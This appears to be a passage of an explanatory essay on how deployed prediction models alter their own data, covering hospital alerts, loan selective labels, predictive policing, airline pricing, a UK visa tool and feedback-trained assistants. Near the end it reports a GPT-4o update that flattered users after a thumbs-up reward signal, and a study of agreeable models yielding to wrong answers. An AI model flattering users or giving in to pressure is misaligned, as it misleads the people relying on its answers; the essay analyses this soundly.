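| Treated before | Treated now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
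|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Better prognosis only | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Better prognosis only | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Worse prognosis only | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Worse prognosis only | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row. If the ward alert's extra treatment is new, the alert belongs in the bottom row, and the fall in its AUC from 0.70 to 0.64 is what a successful alert should produce. In that case, a hospital that switched it off because of the lower AUC would be withdrawing a working alert.

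The harm in the top row can occur even if fast-growing tumours respond no better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. If radiotherapy helps both groups at all, withdrawing it from the patients with the worse prognosis harms them and raises the AUC, however accurate the model was on historical data. In simulations with moderate effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1.

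"Harmful" here refers only to the outcome that the model predicts. The centre restricted radiotherapy because of side effects, which six-month survival doesn't measure. With ECMO, a machine withheld from one patient may save another. A policy can therefore be harmful by this definition and still be defensible. Even so, the theorem shows that a high AUC can't be taken as evidence that no patients are worse off.

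### Why steady calibration is not reassuring

A hospital might check calibration instead, and hope that a good model stays calibrated once doctors start using it. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting this happens only if using the model has left the outcome unchanged. Let f be the model's prediction for one of the groups. Then

calibrated before: f = the group's risk before deployment

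calibrated after: f = the group's risk after deployment

Nobody has retrained the model, so f is the same number in both lines, and the two risks must be equal. Either the group's treatment did not change or the change had no effect. On the ward, a prediction of 40% would still be calibrated after deployment only if staff had ignored the alerts or the treatment had done nothing. (A retrained model can be calibrated to its own effect, as a prediction of 25% would be with an alert threshold of 20%.)

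Van Amsterdam and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that a model that stays calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions. If the cancer centre had instead stopped treating the slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, the model would have remained perfectly calibrated, and 100 people would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for them. The theorem shows that the predicted outcome has not changed, but patients may have gained in some other way.

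### Beyond two groups and a uniform policy

Few hospitals fit this setting. Most models have many inputs, doctors usually treated some patients and not others before the model was introduced, and they don't always follow the threshold when the model is used as decision support. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave other kinds of features and earlier policies to future work.

The warning about AUC still holds, because one example is enough to show that a high AUC doesn't guarantee safety. The table's conclusions are less secure. Suppose doctors used to treat half of each group, and the treatment helps everyone. If they now treat only the patients with the better prognosis, that group's outcomes improve, the other group's get worse, and the AUC rises. Whether more people survive overall depends on the size of each group and how much the treatment helps it, and the AUC doesn't measure either.

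The calibration result depends on each group having its own prediction. When groups share a score, a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. For example, suppose equal numbers of men and women all have a predicted risk of 40%. If alerts lower the women's risk to 30% and raise the men's to 50%, the model remains calibrated overall.

Calibration can hide errors in treatment even at a single point in time. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) constructs a population of 50 men and 50 women in which the model gives everyone a risk of either 80% or 20%:

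| Predicted risk | Men | Women | Average actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10, with an actual risk of 40% | 40, with an actual risk of 90% | 80% |
| 20% | 40, with an actual risk of 10% | 10, with an actual risk of 60% | 20% |

Although the model is perfectly calibrated, doctors who treat everyone with a predicted risk above 50% will treat ten men whose actual risk is below 50% and leave untreated ten women whose actual risk is above it.

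A doctor can also draw the wrong conclusion from a calibrated prediction if she doesn't know how past patients were treated. *2-Step Agent* (2026) models a decision-maker who uses a prediction to update her beliefs about a treatment. In one example, she is wrong about how much of the treatment past patients received, so she concludes from a perfectly calibrated prediction that a beneficial treatment is harmful and stops giving it. If she knew the true historical average, the same prediction would lead her to the right choice. Developers could prevent this mistake by reporting past treatment along with the prediction.

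Hospitals rarely publish enough information to tell these possibilities apart. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a systematic review, found that two-thirds of the studies of sepsis models in use did not report the models' accuracy after deployment. Of the three that did, one reported an improvement and two reported marked declines. Accuracy may decline because a model failed in a new hospital or because its alerts prevented the outcomes it predicted. It may improve because the predictions got better or because patients with poor predicted outcomes received worse care. A change in accuracy therefore does not show by itself whether patients benefited. To determine that, a hospital has to know whom it treated before the model arrived and compare what happened to patients with what would have happened without the model.

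## How decisions limit the data a model learns from

A hospital records an outcome for a patient even if a doctor's treatment has changed it. But a bank that refuses a loan can't observe whether the applicant would have repaid it, which is the problem of selective labels. Employers and courts have the same problem. A court learns whether a defendant would have reoffended before trial only if a judge released them. The problem affects police records only partly, because residents report many crimes. Officers discover other crimes themselves, and they discover more where they patrol.

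### What a lender cannot check

Suppose loan officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of the 600 default. The bank then tests a model on the same applications. The model would have refused 50 of the people the officers approved, and the bank's records show that 20 of them defaulted. But the model would also have approved 100 people the officers refused, and the bank has no record of whether they would have repaid. If all 100 would have repaid, the model's default rate is 40 out of 650, or 6%. If none would have, it is 140 out of 650, or 22%. The officers' rate was 10%, so the bank can't tell whether the model or the officers did better.

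*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes how D'Amour encountered this problem while consulting for a microlending company. He could check the model where it was stricter than the loan officers, but not where it was more lenient.

Selective labels also make some of a model's mistakes harder to correct than others. If a lending model underestimates the risk that a group of applicants will default, it approves them, and their defaults provide the data to correct it. But when it overestimates the risk, it refuses them, so there is no record of whether they would have repaid, and retraining on more approved loans won't correct the error.

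Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting. If a bank approved one in ten self-employed applicants, it could count each approved applicant ten times. But if it approved none, it has no repayment records to weight, and if it approved only those who made a good impression in person, the applicants it rejected may be worse risks. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew.

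### Two districts with equal crime

In policing, each decision about where to patrol affects the records that guide the next one. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for a district, and each ball for a recorded incident. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. A district with more recorded incidents therefore gets more patrols.

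Suppose East has 60 recorded incidents and West has 50, but a patrol has the same 10% chance of discovering a crime in either. After 10,000 patrols, officers have discovered about 1,000 more crimes. The records then depend on the rule for sending patrols and counting what they find:

| Rule | East's record | West's record | East's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send every patrol to the district with the higher record | 1,060 | 50 | 100% |
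| Send patrols in proportion to the records | 605 | 505 | 54.5% |
| Send patrols in proportion, but reweight what they find | 309 | 299 | 50.8% |

Under the top rule, the initial difference of ten incidents decides everything. No officer ever visits West again, so its record can't grow.

Proportional patrols preserve the initial gap on average, although they look fairer. East starts with 54.5% of the records, so it gets 54.5% of the patrols and supplies an average of 54.5% of the new discoveries. Ensign and colleagues show that East's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting counts. With 60 records in East and 50 in West, East's share will usually end up between 45% and 64%, and there is about a one-in-six chance that West ends up with more patrols. Chance discoveries in the early days determine the long-run share, and later data never correct it.

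Ensign and colleagues' correction gives less weight to incidents from places where patrols are frequent. If East gets a share p of the patrols, the software keeps an incident discovered there with probability 1 − p, and one discovered in West with probability p. The average additions per patrol are then

East: p × (East's crime rate) × (1 − p)

West: (1 − p) × (West's crime rate) × p

Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so the additions are proportional to the crime rates, whatever the current allocation. In the example, each district gains about 249 incidents. East's original surplus of ten stays in the record but matters less and less. The correction doesn't fix the top rule, because if nobody patrols West, there are no recorded incidents there to reweight.

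If patrols are allocated in proportion to recorded crime, even a slight difference in crime rates eventually sends them all to one district. Suppose a patrol has an 11% chance of discovering a crime in West and a 10% chance in East. West's record then grows a little faster, which brings it more patrols, and those patrols record more crime. Ensign and colleagues prove that West eventually gets every patrol, although it has only 52% of the crime. This can take a very long time. With these rates, West's record has to grow roughly 2,000-fold before its ratio to East's doubles.

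Larger differences between regions and faster loss of old records speed this up. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols for drug crime in Oakland, with each old record having a 1% chance of disappearing per round. One region had 609 past incidents and another had 7, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first region. Within 1,000 simulated days, the first region was getting essentially all the patrols, whereas a split based on estimated drug use would have given it 61%. With the correction, its share settled near 61%.

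### Crimes that residents report

The main objection to this model is that most police data come from the public rather than from patrols. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that reach the police, while officers on the scene report about 6%. A burglary victim calls the police whether or not a patrol car was nearby.

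Ensign and colleagues included such reports in a second version of the model. In that version, if East and West have equal crime and residents report it accurately, the initial gap disappears in the long run without any correction. If West instead has twice as much crime as East, it should get 66.7% of patrols. Their formula gives it 73.2% when reports and discoveries have equal weight, and 67.1% when discoveries have a weight of only 6%. The objection is therefore strong for burglary or car theft, but much weaker for drug possession, which has no victim to call the police.

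Residents' reports introduce a different bias. If two districts have equal crime, but residents report 60% of it in East and 40% in West, the records will show three crimes in East for every two in West, and East will get more patrols. This gap stays the same size, whereas in a runaway loop it would grow. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá using each district's rates of victimisation and reporting, and found that software predicted fewer hotspots where victims reported less. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may not work if reporting is skewed. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) offers a way to look for this problem by comparing each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas, but an unusual profile doesn't show how much crime goes unreported.

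### What patrols did to real records

PredPol is a commercial program that models crimes somewhat like earthquakes, with each one temporarily raising the risk of another nearby. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2013, officers received a daily map of 20 small target areas, chosen on some days by the algorithm and on others by a police analyst. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler found about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas as in the analyst's. The algorithm's areas also had more reported crime, and arrests per crime were no higher. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's areas and the analyst's.

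Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, but the paper acknowledges limits to its findings. The software used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, not arrests, and the paper warns that results could be worse with arrests or with offences that officers have discretion over. Arrests doubled in the places the software chose, so a program that learned from arrests would have received twice as many records from those places. The trial compared days, so it can't show what happens after years of retraining.

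In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) measured more directly how patrols affect the records. In November 2019, a large American police force changed the list of crimes that PredPol used to choose its target areas. The program kept calculating the old targets but stopped sending them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without extra patrols. Serious property and violent crime fell by about 30% in the targeted areas. Calls about gunshots increased, and recorded traffic incidents probably did too.

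The direction of the feedback therefore depends on which crimes the software counts. Patrols that deter burglary lower the next prediction, while patrols that lead to more traffic stops would raise it if the software counted those stops. This force's software counted gunshot calls along with serious crimes, but the fall in serious crime was several times larger than the change in gunshot calls, so the overall feedback was probably negative. The fall in serious crime is a change in the outcome itself, which Ensign and colleagues' model leaves out because its patrols discover crime without deterring any. Jabri had no data on where patrol cars went, so the results describe the effect of sending officers the targets.

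The loop can occur without sophisticated software. Police have long sent officers to "hot spots" with many recent crimes, and Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, compared that practice with PredPol in a 300-day simulation using Baltimore's crime records. Both had the feedback problem. PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five, but its bias grew faster. In some settings the bias sent too many patrols to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what earlier work on Oakland had found. The simulation assumed that patrols do not deter crime and that residents report 40% of crimes in every neighbourhood, so it is more useful as evidence that the loop varies between cities than as a forecast for Baltimore.

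Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz and Oakland have banned predictive policing, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. If police in those cities returned to hot-spot policing, they still have a version of the same feedback loop.

### The spiral-down effect

Airlines have a similar problem with ticket sales. An airline sells seats on the same flight at a high and a low fare, and protects some seats for customers who will pay the high one. It uses past high-fare sales to decide how many to protect. But some customers who would pay the high fare buy the low one when it is available, so the airline learns that they would have paid more only if the low-fare tickets have run out. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) showed how this can lead an airline to protect fewer and fewer seats.

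Suppose a flight has 100 seats, which the airline sells at $300 or $100. A hundred people try to book early, in random order. Half of them will pay $300 if the $100 tickets run out, and the other half will pay only $100. Later, 20 business travellers arrive who buy only $300 tickets. For each new flight, the airline reserves as many seats for sale at $300 as it sold at that fare on the previous flight.

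| Flight | Seats protected | Low-fare sales | High-fare sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 60 | $20,000 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 50 | $19,000 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 45 | $18,500 |
| Eventually | 40 | 60 | 40 | $18,000 |

On the first flight, the airline protects 80 of its 100 seats for customers paying the $300 fare. Ten flexible customers get cheap tickets. The other 40 pay $300, as do the 20 business travellers, so the airline sells 60 high-fare seats and flies with 20 seats empty. Protecting 80 seats looks like a mistake, so the airline protects only 60 on the next flight. This time 20 flexible customers get cheap tickets, high-fare sales fall to 50, and the forecast of high-fare demand falls again. The airline would have done best to protect all 100 seats. It would have sold 70 of them for a total of $21,000, even with 30 left empty.

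By the end, the airline protects 40 seats for high-fare customers and sells all 40, so the forecast is perfectly accurate. If the airline judged its model by forecast error, it would think the model had improved with every flight.

Airlines adjust for the fact that sales understate demand when a flight sells out, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the flexible customers who bought cheap tickets are still missing from the count of high-fare demand. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) simulated a 100-seat flight on which the best choice was to protect 95 seats. A slightly wrong model of its customers led the airline to protect 70. When the airline kept updating that model with its own sales, the number fell to the worst possible level, and the airline earned less than it would have without the updates.

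### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Differences between operators can supply some of the missing outcomes. An applicant whom one loan officer refuses might have been approved by another. Suppose a bank randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each of two officers. The strict officer approves 500, of whom 25 default. The lenient one approves 700, of whom 65 default. If the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would, the extra 200 approvals account for the extra 40 defaults. The bank can infer that 20% of these borderline applicants default, even though the strict officer's records contain no repayment outcomes for them.

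The bank can also use the lenient officer's cases to test a model. The model picks 200 of the 700 approved applicants to refuse, and the bank counts the defaults among the remaining 500, whose outcomes are all on record. If there are fewer than 25, the model has performed better than the strict officer at the same approval rate. Researchers have used this method, called contraction, to compare algorithms with judges who decide on bail.

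Neither calculation shows what would have happened to the 300 people whom even the lenient officer refused. Depending on them, the default rate among all 1,000 applicants could be anything from 6.5% to 36.5%. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, set out what a bank must assume to get a single figure:

- Among applicants with the same recorded features, assignment to an officer is as good as random.
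- The officers differ in how many such applicants they approve.
- Who the officer is affects the recorded outcome only through the approval. This fails if the lenient officer also helps borrowers to repay.
- Every kind of applicant has some chance of approval.
- Whatever officers notice that isn't in the data must not link an applicant's risk of default to how much the choice of officer matters for their approval.

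Under all five assumptions, the default rate for everyone is the extra defaults divided by the extra approvals, or 20% here. The last assumption is the hardest to believe because it requires the 200 borderline applicants to be as risky, on average, as all applicants with the same recorded features. Officers approve people who seem safe and refuse those who seem risky, so the borderline group would match the average only by luck. Chen and colleagues consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong, and also derive ranges that don't require the last assumption.

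De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using agreement between experts where no outcomes exist. If experienced loan officers would all refuse a certain kind of applicant, the developer can train the model as though those applicants had defaulted. But any prejudice the officers share then becomes part of the data.

Decision support can remove this source of information. If both officers start following the same score and approve the same 600 kinds of applicant, the bank has no extra approvals to learn from. Their decisions may be more consistent and even better on average, but the bank loses its evidence about where the threshold should be.

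### Decisions taken partly to learn

A bank can also create the missing data deliberately by lending to some people it would normally refuse, which is called exploration. Suppose the bank earns $100 on each loan that a customer repays and loses $600 on each default. It refuses self-employed applicants because it thinks there is an 80% chance that 23% of them would default and a 20% chance that only 8% would. It therefore expects to lose an average of $40 per loan.

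A trial of 100 loans would therefore cost $4,000 on average. It would produce about 23 defaults or about 8, depending on the true rate, and that difference is usually enough to tell which rate is right. If the rate is 8%, each later loan earns $44, so 5,000 further applicants would bring in $220,000. A one-in-five chance of that is worth $44,000, so the trial is a good investment. With only 100 further applicants, that chance would be worth $880, and the bank shouldn't run the trial.

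The value of exploration also falls as the bank learns. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) shows this for applicants the bank cannot tell apart. The best policy is to accept them as long as their estimated chance of success is above a threshold, which rises as outcomes accumulate.

The bank's calculation leaves out the harm to borrowers. If the default rate is 23%, 23 people will have defaulted on loans the bank expected many of them to struggle to repay, and their credit records will suffer. In bail decisions, the risk falls on people whom released defendants might harm. Exploration there can only mean releasing more defendants, since detaining people reveals nothing about what they would have done if released. A hospital can reasonably give a few extra blood tests to patients who seem to be low-risk, but it can't withhold a treatment it believes in just to improve a model.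 Sending some patrols to districts with few recorded crimes requires little effort, but it exposes residents to more police stops.

Exploration is easiest to defend in borderline cases, where experts already disagree and either decision is reasonable. A less intrusive option is to randomise only the advice. D'Amour discusses trials in which a person makes every decision but receives an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. Researchers can use these trials to compare people's decisions with and without the advice, but can't fully determine how the algorithm would perform alone.

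Some exploration is unplanned, because people don't always follow recommendations. Schmit and Riquelme (2018), in *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems*, modelled users who combine a platform's scores with their own tastes. If tastes vary enough, users try every item often enough for the platform to learn efficiently from unbiased feedback. Simple averages of their ratings are biased even with unlimited data, because a top-ranked item also attracts people who like it only mildly, while a low-ranked one attracts only those who love it.

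Overrides of a lending model also give a biased sample of the applicants it would refuse. Suppose the model recommends refusing 400 applicants, and officers approve 20 of them anyway because something in the interview reassured them. If one of the 20 defaults, the 5% default rate reflects how well the officers chose their exceptions, and the bank cannot assume that the same rate would apply to the other 380.

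## How users' corrections, ratings and tactics change the model

When a doctor dismisses an alert or an office worker clicks a thumbs-down, the developer can use that response to adjust the model. These signals are easy to collect and arrive immediately, whereas the true outcome may not be known for months, if ever. But people usually form these judgements after seeing the model's output, and they sometimes choose a response to change what the model does next.

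### When an override becomes a label

Suppose the ward alert flags a patient and the doctor clicks "dismiss". If the developer retrains the model on such clicks, hers becomes a label that means "not deteriorating". But she may have thought the patient was deteriorating and kept him on the ward because intensive care was full, or because he didn't want to go. If the software records every dismissal the same way, the new model may learn to give lower scores at times of day when beds are usually short.

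Even a label that answers the right question can be poor if the model's advice influenced it. Suppose a doctor and a model are each right on 80% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and their errors are unrelated. In one arrangement, the doctor records her judgement before seeing the model's answer. In the other, she sees the model's answer first and adopts it in half of the cases where she would have disagreed, regardless of who is right.

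| | Doctor judges first | Doctor sees the answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong, label corrects it | 160 | 80 |
| Model wrong, label repeats the error | 40 | 120 |
| Model right, label confirms it | 640 | 720 |
| Model right, label contradicts it | 160 | 80 |
| Correct labels | 800 | 800 |

Both sets of labels are 80% correct, so checking their accuracy would show no difference. But labels given after the advice repeat 120 of the model's 200 errors instead of 40. With enough data, a new model can average out random mistakes, but not those copied from the old model, because they tend to fall on the same kinds of patient.

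A doctor's agreement is weaker evidence that the model was right if she saw its answer before making her own judgment. A doctor who judges first agrees with 80% of the model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so her agreement raises the probability that the model was right from 80% to 94%. If she sees the answer first, she agrees with 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, so her agreement raises the probability only to 86%. An override lowers it to 50% in both cases, but she overrides the model half as often when she sees its answer first. If she always deferred to the model, the developer would learn nothing new about its errors from her labels.

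Correcting a system also affects what people think of it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), people reviewed a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Those who corrected the boxes thought the system was less accurate, and trusted it less, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Telling participants that the system was learning from their corrections made no significant difference. The effect disappeared in a text task, where participants adjusted a list of words that indicated a paragraph's topic. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a single correct list, which makes editing feel more like adapting the system to one's own view than repairing it. A hospital that asks doctors to correct an alert's errors may therefore get better labels, but the doctors may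 also rely on the alert less.

### Visa refusals as evidence of risk

Until 2020, the British government used a system in which officials' decisions counted as evidence about the people whose cases they had decided. The Home Office's Streaming Tool rated each visa application green, amber or red, and a caseworker then decided it. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains that a red rating meant closer scrutiny, and that a caseworker who wanted to approve a red application had to justify this to a more senior officer. About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones.

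The Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities and automatically rated their applications red. A nationality could get onto the list if its nationals had a high number of "adverse events", which included overstaying a visa, working without permission and having a visa application refused.

Suppose that applicants of two nationalities are otherwise identical, and that 2% of those who get a visa overstay it. One nationality is on the list, the other gets green ratings, and applicants are refused at the rates above.

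| Out of 1,000 applicants | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 5 | 514 |
| Admitted and overstayed | 20 | 10 |
| Adverse events | 25 | 524 |

The listed nationality has 21 times as many adverse events, although its people behave the same way. It has fewer overstays, because fewer of its applicants got in. The real gap in refusals must partly reflect weaker applications, so the example exaggerates the tool's effect. Still, a high count could mean either that a nationality's visitors broke the rules or that the Home Office had already chosen to distrust its applicants.

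A lender that refuses an applicant knows that it has no repayment record for that person. The Home Office had no equivalent record for the people it refused, but it treated its own refusals as misconduct on their part. This required only a list and a count, not machine learning. The Home Office never disclosed how the tool weighted its other factors.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with the legal organisation Foxglove. The charity argued that the tool discriminated by race, that its feedback loop made it irrational, and that it encouraged confirmation bias in officials, according to *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) by Monckton Chambers, whose barristers represented the charity. Foxglove also cited a 2017 report in which the official inspector of borders and immigration called the tool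 a "de facto decision-making tool".

The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory, but its lawyers wrote on 3 August 2020 that the department would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. The letter set a deadline of 30 October for the redesign, according to Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm*. ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023* found that the Home Office was using an "interim workflow routing solution".

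The way the feedback loop worked is well documented, but its size is unknown. No court ruled on it, and the published documents contain no figures showing that earlier refusals worsened a nationality's rating. Measuring the effect would have required approving some red applications regardless of the rating, or at least checking decisions on all three colours. The chief inspector had asked for such checks the year before. His recommendation, reproduced in the Home Office's *Network consolidation ICIBI formal response*, called for an auditable review of all three ratings and a public explanation of how the tool worked.

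### A slight bias that a model amplifies

The Streaming Tool's labels were deliberately wrong, but a model can also do harm with slightly biased labels. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested this in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024).

Glickman and Sharot first showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The right answer was "sad" half the time, but participants chose it about 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on the participants' answers, and it chose "sad" about 65% of the time. When they trained the same network on the correct answers instead, it had no such bias.

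A simple example shows how 53% "sad" answers from people can become 65% from a model. Suppose that of 1,000 groups of faces, 350 are clearly sad, 350 are clearly happy and 300 are hard to tell. People get the clear ones right and call 60% of the unclear ones sad, which makes 350 + 180 = 530 sad answers. A model that always gives the most common answer will call all 300 unclear ones sad, for a total of 650. If it displayed "60% sad" for each of them instead, it would repeat the bias without amplifying it. The real network was more complicated, but the example suggests that a system that shows probabilities is less likely to amplify bias than one that shows a single answer.

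The biased network then advised new participants. They judged each group of faces, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. When it disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time. The share of "sad" judgments among their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, also rose from about 50% to about 56%, so they had picked up the bias themselves. When the advice came from other people instead, participants changed their answers much less often and their bias did not rise significantly.

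In another experiment, participants estimated what share of a cloud of moving dots was going to the right, with advice from an algorithm that was accurate, biased or erratic. The biased algorithm made their own estimates more biased, and the accurate one made them more accurate. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had influenced them about equally. People therefore can't easily tell whether an algorithm is improving their judgment or biasing it.

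Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, in which small errors grow into much larger ones. They trained a model on people's answers and showed its output to new people, but they did not train a second model on the new people's responses. Their experiments therefore do not show whether the bias would keep growing in later rounds. The tasks were also quick and had no consequences, and the participants had no other information about the faces or dots, whereas a doctor can examine her patient.

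### Advice drawn from stored decisions

Users' decisions can change a system's advice immediately, without retraining its language model. *Incremental Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) presents such a system, called iRAG. In ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant passages in a fixed collection of documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. iRAG's collection starts empty, and the software adds the question and the final decision after each case. When a similar question arrives, it retrieves up to five earlier cases for the model to consult.

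Suppose a support worker tells a customer that refunds take five days, when the correct answer is ten. The software stores the answer as a precedent. When another customer asks about refunds, the language model reads the precedent and suggests five days. If a second worker accepts that suggestion, there are two precedents for the wrong answer. But each precedent is a readable record, so a supervisor who discovers the mistake could find and remove those records, which is much easier than removing one bad label from a trained model.

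The system gains authority as its answers agree more often with people's. At first it only observes, comparing its answers with theirs in the background. Once agreement is above 70% over at least 30 cases, it shows users its answer and the precedents when it disagrees with them. Above 80%, it decides cases alone and asks a person only when it lacks evidence. If agreement falls below 55%, it goes back to observing. The agreement rate can give recent cases more weight than old ones.

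Agreement is a weak measure because it compares the model with the user's final decision, which the user makes after seeing the model's objection. Suppose the model and a user would independently agree on 70% of cases, and the user switches to the model's answer in half of the rest. Measured agreement is then 85%, which is enough for the system to start deciding alone, even if the user's first answer was right in every dispute. The system's decisions then enter the collection as precedents, and the agreement figure does not change unless a person flags an error. Mazzoni and Failla acknowledge the problem and recommend periodic human review.

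The test of iRAG used 2,000 synthetic support tickets for a product that changed every quarter, and no real people took part. Three simulated users answered the tickets: a chief executive who was always right, an expert who was reliable on one topic, and an intern who was reliable on easy questions but gave last quarter's answer when something had changed. The comparison system also stored past decisions but decided every case it could from the start.

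| Share of later tickets with a changed answer | Users alone | Comparison system | iRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.5% wrong | 5.5% wrong | 5.5% to 7.6% wrong |
| 40% | 17.2% wrong | 14.0% wrong | 9.5% to 10.5% wrong |

When answers changed often, iRAG did better than the comparison system but decided fewer cases alone. It decided between 26% and 36%, depending on how quickly it was set to forget old precedents, while the comparison system decided 60%. When answers seldom changed, deciding fewer cases alone did not improve results. Giving less weight to old precedents reduced errors on tickets whose answer had changed but increased them on the others. With 10% change, it prevented about 12 errors and caused more than 40.

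The test was favourable to iRAG in two ways. The chief executive answered all of the first quarter's tickets and the first 100 of each later quarter, so the collection began with correct precedents. The simulated users accepted the system's objections only when a second check by a language model found them correct. Real users would sometimes accept a wrong objection, and their mistakes would become precedents.

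### What a thumbs-up rewards

A rating is a weaker signal than a correction because it doesn't include the right answer. But ratings take only a second to give, so companies collect a lot of them. Pipeline Mag's *The AI Feature That Helped Most Got Rated Least Helpful* (2026) reports a survey of 40 products with generative AI features. Of these, 32 let users give feedback, most commonly with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Most users have little reason to click either. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), evaluators of feedback forms complained that the forms rarely explained how users would benefit. People who do rate answers may not be typical of those who use them.

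In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed poor ideas. OpenAI, quoted in Pipeline Mag, said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. A reward signal scores each answer during training, and the model shifts towards answers with higher scores. According to OpenAI, the new signal "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had limited flattery.

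Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7. Of the users who see the frank answer, 60% would click thumbs-up, compared with 80% for the flattering one. If the total reward is

primary signal + k × share of thumbs-up

then the frank answer scores higher as long as the weight k is below 0.5. At k = 1, it gets 1.4 and the flattering one 1.5. Training pushes the model towards whichever is ahead, so a moderate increase in k can reverse its behaviour without any change in what users like.

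These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish its own. It said only that the ratings had probably contributed, because the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. The ratings were also misleading before the release. In OpenAI's trials, users liked the new model, while some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and released it.

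Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested how people rate such behaviour. They compared four versions of one language model. One was told to put accuracy first, one to be gently agreeable and one to be extremely agreeable, while the fourth had no particular instructions. On a test in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version with no particular instructions 59.6% and the extremely agreeable version 8.7%. About 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails they had written.

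Users penalized disagreement in this study, rating the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they did not rate the two agreeable versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, so a developer could not tell from the satisfaction scores whether a model gave in 40% of the time or almost always. The accuracy figures come from a separate test, however, and the policy questions had no right answers, so users were not knowingly preferring false statements.

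### The more useful assistant that people rated lower

People can also give a low rating to a system that helped them. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research had 297 people write two professional briefs with an AI assistant, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on hybrid work. For the first brief, a random half had an assistant that made them plan. Before drafting, it asked who the reader was, what the brief should achieve and how to divide up the task. The others had an ordinary chat window, which everyone used for the second brief.

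People who had to plan wrote first briefs that were 0.29 standard deviations better. They kept most of that advantage on the second brief (0.21), without the planning questions, and they gave the assistant clearer instructions. Yet they rated the assistant about a third of a point lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale, felt less in control and found the work more demanding. A company that chose between the two designs based on user satisfaction would have rejected the one that produced better work.

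The low ratings may have been justified. Planning raised the average time on the first brief from 16 minutes to 28. A difference of 0.29 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen brief from the planning group would be better than one from the other group about 58% of the time. A busy person could reasonably think that gain wasn't worth 12 extra minutes. But people gave the rating before they had written the second brief, so it didn't reflect the benefit that came later.

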